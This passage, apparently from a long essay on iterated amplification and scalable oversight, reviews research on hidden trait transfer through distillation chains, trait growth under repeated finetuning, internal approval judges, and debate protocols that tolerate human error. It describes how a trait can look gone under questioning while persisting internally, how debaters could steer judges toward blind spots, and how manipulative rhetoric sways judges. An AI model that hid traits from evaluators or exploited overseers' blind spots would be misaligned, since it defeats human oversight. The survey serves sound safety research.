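All of these experiments stop after one step from teacher to student, while iterated amplification repeats the step many times. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times in a row. They trained a model on 90 examples until it named the owl in every answer about animals, then had it produce 30,000 lists of numbers and removed everything but digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained, and that copy wrote the lists for the next one. They ran three separate chains.

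The first student mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of its answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them in 300 tries. Most of the loss came at the first step, and the trait faded slowly after that.

Tenth-generation students could also appear to have lost the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instructions, those students didn't mention owls once in 180 answers, although the first teachers still did so about 80 per cent of the time. Yet the students' internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. When the experimenters added the difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model to the original model's activity, the original model began to mention owls, even without the instructions. Developers who tested a late model only by asking it questions without those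 instructions would have concluded that the trait was gone.

The three chains may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of them for the unusually large share of the teacher's lists that passed the filter. Among teachers whose preference for owls seemed equally strong, the filter removed between 3.5 and 98.5 per cent of each teacher's output.

This is the closest of these experiments to repeated distillation, but it has neither a human nor an amplification step. The trait also enters only once, at the start, whereas H takes part in every round of iterated amplification. Suppose that each round keeps 90 per cent of whatever quirk is already in the model. A quirk that entered once would shrink to about 35 per cent of its original size after ten rounds. If H added another 3 points of it in every round, it would level off at

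3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 points

and stay there. Fading is therefore some protection against accidents in an early model, and none against a steady habit of Hugh's.

A quirk could also grow over repeated rounds of training. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by repeatedly training models on their predecessors' writing, this time with the trait visible in the text. They used seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and counted a trait as growing if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth round or later.

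When each new model imitated the last one's text, traits mostly held steady or faded. The trait grew in 12 of the 270 runs in which models learned from documents. Growth was also fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in a model that started from 24 examples but died out in one that started from 26. Where a trait grew, the writing usually got worse, and one model ended up producing little but emoji.

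Training on preferences gave a different result. Roe and colleagues rewarded each new model for answering like its predecessor and unlike the original model, and continued from the predecessor's weights. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. When they started each round from the original weights instead, the growth mostly stopped.

The judge in this set-up always prefers the latest model's answers. A real Hugh would be more critical, but he might come close to this if he read one model's reports every day and came to think of their style as the proper one. That makes approval the riskier of the two routes over many rounds. Iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues describe it falls between the two set-ups, since X learns by imitation but never goes back to its starting weights. In the full scheme, a real person's decisions would also enter the data throughout, which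 could either weaken or strengthen a growing quirk. No human rated anything in these runs, so we can't tell from them which would happen.

### A judge inside the system

H′ is separate from the model and writes the answers it is trained on. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes considers a stand-in for the person that is part of the system's own planning.

He starts from a comparison by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. A system that tries to maximize some measure of success will tamper with the measure. One solution is to have it judge every plan by the current measure, on which a plan to tamper scores badly. Similarly, a system that tries to win a person's approval will deceive or manipulate the person. The matching solution is to have it judge every plan by what the person would think of it now, since hardly anyone would approve in advance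 of a plan to brainwash them.

No real person could judge the plans. They would be in the AI's own internal terms, which people can't read, and Byrnes estimates that there would be billions or trillions of them. Even someone going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second. So the system needs a learned substitute for the person, and Byrnes sees two problems with that.

The substitute can judge plans differently from the real person. A substitute for Hugh that wrongly approved only one plan in a million would be a very good likeness, but over a billion plans it would still approve about a thousand that Hugh would reject. A planner that searches for plans the substitute approves will tend to find those thousand, much as a model that Hugh scores will find the land costs he overlooks.

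The other problem is that the substitute knows only what the person knows. Suppose the AI is inventing a new kind of nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a term Byrnes made up. Hugh has no idea what that means, so his substitute doesn't either, and it can't tell whether the plan is good. A commenter suggested that people have the same difficulty. The most gifted may choose mathematics, where others can check their work, and avoid philosophy, where others can't. If so, the example of humans doesn't prove that the problem can be solved.

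Iterated amplification's answer to the second problem is that Hugh wouldn't judge the plan alone, because a tree of copies could first work out what the resonances are. Byrnes doesn't believe this answer. He thinks systems trained this way would never be powerful enough to matter much, and compares their likely importance to internet search engines. He has also argued that imitation can't teach a system how to keep learning.

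Byrnes keeps the idea of the internalised judge because he thinks people have one. His example is a man who is honest because he admires someone, also called Hugh, who values honesty. This Hugh needn't be present, competent in the man's line of work, or even real. Byrnes mentions Jesus and cartoon characters, and says that only the man's *beliefs* about his idol's values matter. Applied to AI, this would mean that a system inherits its own picture of Hugh, which could be better or worse than the real Hugh. Choosing an admirable Hugh would help only to the extent that the picture resembled him.

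One reader of the essay thought that Byrnes was underrating iterated amplification. The reader pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had solved an open problem in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. The reader concluded that any argument that systems of this general kind can't become superhuman would wrongly rule out results like this one, unless the argument is only that the superhuman system wouldn't be aligned. OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.4 Pro by iterated amplification, so the example is better evidence against general pessimism than for iterated amplification in particular.

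The same reader argued that the AI didn't start with the concept of the resonances and must have built it from simpler ones, so the developers could reward it for explanations that the simulated person can follow well enough to rerun the experiments. If no such explanation exists, the simulated person should reject the plan. The reader also doubted that people get their sense of approval from one admired individual rather than from the whole group they identify with. A model that works among thousands of copies of itself might come to seek the copies' approval, and its values could then drift along with theirs, whoever the original Hugh was.

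## Can the protocol be designed to tolerate a flawed human?

Any Hugh the developers choose will have blind spots, and a model trained on his answers will inherit some of them. Some researchers therefore assume the human is flawed and try to design a protocol whose final answer is still correct.

If Hugh always gets 2 per cent of questions wrong, a protocol that tolerates his errors would have to produce the right answer to a 100-question task even when one or two of his answers were wrong and nobody knew which.

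### Debate and the tree

Most work on such rules concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a person picks the winner. The dispute narrows, as in Christiano's one-pixel game, until it depends on a question the person can judge directly.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving (2025) asks how a debate could cope with human mistakes. He starts from a program M that would give a safe answer if it ran in full and could ask a person enough questions. M is typically a tree that repeatedly splits a question into smaller ones, with people answering the smallest.

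That is close to HCH, so the work bears on amplification too. Running M in full takes far too much labour (1.11 billion person-days for the ten-level tree). A debate saves nearly all of it, because the debaters follow only the branch they disagree about and the person judges only the question at its end. But at best the debate gives the answer that the full tree would have given, so any errors that Hugh's blind spots cause in the tree's answer will also appear in the debate's.

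### Errors in unknown places

Irving treats the person as a function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The function returns a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. Hugh might get an ordinary cost question right 92 per cent of the time and never get a blind-spot question right.

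M can cope with Hugh's occasional mistakes by repeating a question, but to avoid a blind spot it has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Irving thinks this would be hard for M. Developers are more likely to have a program that would be safe if Hugh made no mistakes, or only random ones, but isn't safe with the real Hugh. They then need to make an assumption about his mistakes and change the program or the debate so that the result is safe whenever the assumption is true.

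Irving's candidate, called claim G, is that when a question x comes from the distribution µ,

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε

Here µ describes how often each question comes up, and ε is a small number such as 0.02. G limits how much Hugh gets wrong, but not which questions he gets wrong. Irving hopes that developers can deal with errors in known places by other means.

### Letting a debater overrule Hugh

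Irving's rule applies to a debate between two AI systems, Alice (not the customer of the same name) and Bob. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Before the debate, Bob marks some of the questions that the person might have to answer, up to a fraction ε of all questions as measured by µ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

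Suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and ε is 2 per cent, so Bob may mark two. Alice says that transit design A will be cheaper than B. Her evidence comes from five cities that have built both, and M goes with the majority. If Hugh judges that A was cheaper in all five, Bob can reverse two of his answers and Alice still wins three to two. If Hugh judges that A was cheaper in only four, Bob can reverse two and Alice loses three to two.

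If G is true, Hugh is wrong about at most two questions. Bob can mark those two and put in the right answers, so Hugh's mistakes can't make a false statement win. But Bob may be dishonest and use his two marks to replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice therefore wins only if she has an argument that survives errors on any set of questions up to the size of ε. As a result, some true statements lose, perhaps including the one that four cities out of five supported. When deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, it is better to reject a true statement than to accept a false one.

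This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob can mark only sets of questions he can describe efficiently. Irving expects something meaningful would still hold but isn't confident.

Writing down Bob's marks is also impractical, because he has to decide in advance about every possible question. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob once he has seen the question under debate. The snapshot, called Cliff, says whether Bob would reject a given question, and the program resets Cliff after each use so that his earlier replies can't influence later ones. The program then tries Cliff on random questions from µ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would still need to have done a lot of thinking beforehand. He could instead work out his rejections as the debate goes down the tree, but the same question may come up in different branches,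 and Irving doesn't know how to divide the rejections between them.

### Which arguments survive?

Wei Dai, who had pressed Christiano on the impoverished overseer, asked under Irving's post what sort of question has an argument this robust. He offered an analogy suggesting there may be few such questions. In it, Hugh is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever, which no ordinary program can work out in every case. Alice and Bob are debating whether one particular program, T, will stop. Bob can mark T and every other program whose behaviour bears on T, because together they are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice then has very little chance of winning unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

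The same thing happens to the five cities when the list of questions is realistic. If there are a million equally likely questions, Bob may mark 20,000 of them, which covers all five. Alice needs evidence that he can't cover, such as questions that each make up more than 2 per cent of µ, or a very large family of questions that all bear on her claim, from which the program picks a few at random after Bob has made his marks. If the family makes up a tenth of µ, Bob can spoil at most a fifth of it. Provided that the honest answers all favour Alice, a majority of 25 random picks would then go against her only about 0.04 per cent of the time.

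So the rule suits claims with plentiful evidence, such as whether tunnels tend to overrun their budgets, much better than claims that rest on one unusual fact about the ground under this city. Irving answered Dai's other question, about ε, but not this one.

Later work on debate also rules out fragile arguments. In a protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or choose one subclaim for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

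One example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a lie by checking one at random. If she says only 50 support it, a single lie would be enough to change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore counts the 50-paper argument as a loss for Alice.

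If Bob has a one in four chance of following the lie at each step, he will follow it through all five rounds about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. Five thousand debates would have about a 99 per cent chance of exposing it, whereas checking the whole tree would mean judging 99⁵, or 9.5 billion, subclaims.

Alice's margin also allows for some of Hugh's mistakes. If she knows that Hugh would wrongly reject two of her 66 papers, she can concede both and still have a comfortable majority. She can't do this if a mistaken theory makes him reject thirty. The proof takes people's judgments as given, so it provides no standard by which Hugh could be wrong.

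An earlier protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), handles the same class of problems. One debater estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and a person's judgment again settles the last round. This protocol's guarantee holds on average across questions, while the protocol of Li and colleagues has a guarantee for each question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that only asks the person questions and reads the replies can need substantially fewer questions than theirs. To do better, researchers would need to know something about how people reach their answers.

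### The questions that reach Hugh

Irving points out that the rule is misleading until someone specifies µ. µ could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally get, or the induced distribution of questions that reach the person once the debaters have learned to play well. Irving expects the two to be very different.

Suppose Hugh is wrong about one natural question in 1,000, and these are exactly the questions about unusual soil. Debaters who discover this have a reason to steer every dispute toward unusual soil. If 60 per cent of the questions that reach him are now about unusual soil, he gets 60 per cent of his questions wrong, although his abilities haven't changed.

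Measuring ε against either distribution causes trouble. Under the natural distribution, G may well be true, but Bob's small allowance of marks could cover nearly every question that actually comes up. He could then overwrite almost all of Hugh's answers, and Alice would hardly ever win. Under the induced distribution, Bob can overwrite Hugh's answers to only a small share of the questions that come up, but Hugh may be wrong about a much larger share, and false statements can win again. Developers can at least observe the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, while they may not know the natural one. In both cases, Irving says, G remains an assumption.

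Amplification has the same difficulty without any debaters, because Hugh answers questions that his copies write, and a question three levels down may be unlike anything people ask each other. Training can also make a small error rate misleading. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when human approval shapes AI research, the remaining errors are mostly the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. A Hugh who misses one error in a hundred in ordinary reports could miss nearly all the errors in reports that training has optimised to satisfy him.

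### Measuring how often Hugh is wrong

Dai also asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can test, but many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer.

Irving gave two replies. Sometimes developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team with more expertise and time. Comparing Hugh's answers with the team's would give some idea of his error rate, provided that the developers know µ, which is hard. Failing that, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want done, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing."

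The first reply works for mistakes that a careful team wouldn't make. It fails for mistakes that the whole team shares, such as physicists' belief in the aether in 1880. Under the second reply, we can choose how much error the protocol tolerates, but not how much Hugh makes. If he is wrong about 2 per cent of questions and the system becomes useless when the tolerance is set above 0.5 per cent, G is false at every useful setting.

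Confirming that ε is small is slow, even with an answer key. Hugh would have to answer about 3,000 random test questions without a mistake before the developers could be 95 per cent confident that his error rate was below 0.1 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing such tests from tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert can't. The expert supplies the answer key, and researchers measure how much a protocol helps the non-expert.

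Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was much too simple. People make more mistakes when ill, tired, rushed or manipulated, and the rate also depends on the person and the task. Tiredness mostly produces scattered mistakes, while manipulation produces mistakes in a chosen direction. Dearnaley suggested having AI systems study these patterns and correct for them. That would require AI systems that already aim to do the research well, which is part of what the developers were trying to achieve.

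### People who know that the AI is usually right

Experiments with people give some evidence about how large ε might be. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after watching a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The gain on related subtopics was smaller and could easily have been chance. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that when 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories, rhetoric designed to exploit common biases moved verdicts towards whichever side used it. They had kept only rhetoric that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debaters might have less effect, but training would select for whatever rhetoric works.

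In iterated amplification, H works with a model that becomes right most of the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in this case that the AI is probably right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. They knew it was right most of the time, and its first answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying those first answers.

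Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This made no significant difference overall, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite a wrong first answer from the model. In 40 of them, the person caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. That method would fail against a model whose mistakes were consistent.

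The second study gave people much better conditions. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions over several weeks, with about twenty minutes of online research per question. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| Group | Average accuracy |
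|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4 every time | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its list of points and online research | 73% |
| Online research with no AI help (10 people) | 73% |

After their research, people in both main groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. They probably treated support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. The lists may have failed because they weren't very good, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

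The scores of the ten people without AI help varied widely. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106, and two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to show how common such researchers are. But the spread suggests that averages can hide large differences between candidates for H, and that seeing the AI's answer first may pull strong and weak candidates towards the same result.

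Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, about 4.5 against 5.6, and a repeat of the experiment found the same pattern. This suggests that many people gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. On a reading-comprehension test, the number of messages made no difference.

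That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. If Hugh knows 30 per cent of the answers and a model that is right 75 per cent of the time handles the rest, together they get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5 per cent. Once the model also knows everything Hugh knows, they get 75 per cent, and he contributes nothing. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version of the paper, cautions that the lack of benefit applies only to the simple protocols and settings it tested. None of the participants split questions or judged a full debate.

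Even so, the results suggest that ε isn't a fixed property of a person. Hugh may be wrong about 2 per cent of questions when he works alone, and about a quite different set after he has read X's answers. The new mistakes will tend to be X's mistakes, which are the ones the developers need him to catch. Hiding X's answer might not be enough, because people often guess what a model would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of evaluators who already expect a powerful model to be right about most things and must decide whether it is telling the truth about being aligned.

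Using an AI judge wouldn't remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim about the result of an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Blocking all influence from such claims also removed some helpful corrections.

### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

Choosing which questions to give people and what to show them produces better results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. They also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web. They ran it fifty times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

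The fact-checker was more accurate than people overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the fact-checker. Jain and colleagues therefore gave people only those sentences.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
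| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence that the AI found | 91.3% |

Of nine kinds of AI help tried on the uncertain sentences, only one made people significantly more accurate overall. It showed them search results and quotations from web pages without any conclusion. This raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI's verdict was right and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than they were unaided when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, avoided that harm but didn't help. This is a weak test of debate, because the AI had no training in arguing both sides and the raters had a lot to read.

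In a later round, when the raters had more practice, one person working alone was right 82.7 per cent of the time. Dividing the sentences between people and AI still helped, but the evidence no longer did, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 per cent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may make the result look better than it is.

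The study gives developers a practical way to work around some of Hugh's errors. If the model's confidence is a good guide to where H is better than the model, they can use H there and the model elsewhere. The study also suggests a change to the tree. Each Hugh normally receives his copies' conclusions, the kind of help that led people to trust the AI too much. If the copies sent up quotations and figures instead, he could form his own view, though he would have more to read and the tree would get less done. People can check a sentence about a public fact against a web page, but for the hardest questions in the tree there may be no such page, and no answer key from which to learn where the model's confidence is reliable.

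### What research on judgment could supply

Choosing a form for G takes knowledge of people as well as mathematics. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, who include Irving, argue that human judgments enter at every stage of training and that researchers have examined them remarkably little. They list five weaknesses to study:

- People's judgments are biased and depend on context.
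- People hold different values and dispute them.
- People have limited attention and can check only so much.
- People are limited in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- People can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by several of the same researchers, mentions some distortions that psychologists have studied for decades. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. A number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. People often stop searching when they find an answer that is good enough. Researchers have rarely applied these findings to the open-ended judgments of text used to train AI systems.

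If they did, developers could move some of Hugh's errors out of ε. Suppose half of his 2 per cent comes from being influenced by the first figure he reads. The developers could have one copy estimate a cost before seeing anyone else's figure, and the protocol would then need to tolerate only 1 per cent. These experiments could also use questions that trained debaters or deep trees produce, not just the ones people usually meet. Someone would have to repeat the experiments as the systems changed, because the raters at Google DeepMind needed different help after a few rounds of practice.

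### What the rules still ask of Hugh

A protocol based on G makes no assumption about Hugh's motives, because G counts wrong answers whatever their cause. A Hugh who lies about one question in a hundred fits G as well as one who is honestly mistaken equally often. An occasional lapse of the sort Christiano wanted reliability amplification to remove would also count as an error.

Such protocols do require people to be competent at a few particular steps. In the debates of Li and colleagues, people must be able to tell whether a proposed set of subclaims would settle the claim. A debater can point out a missing subclaim, but that helps only if the person recognises that it matters. This was also hard for Ought's judges, who mostly failed to notice when an argument left out necessary evidence.

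Some of the small questions also remain matters of judgment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Experts may disagree about this no matter how finely a tree divides the work. Division is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training judges, giving them better tools and organising structured discussions would all improve the answers, but probably not by enough.

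G also assumes that questions have right answers. Hugh can be wrong about whether a tunnel will cost more than 200 million. But when he decides how much a cost that falls decades from now should count, his error rate is undefined until someone specifies what would make his answer wrong. The developers could count him as wrong whenever his answer differs from what the city's residents would choose after thinking about it. Bob would then be correcting Hugh towards the residents' values, which the developers would first have to find out.
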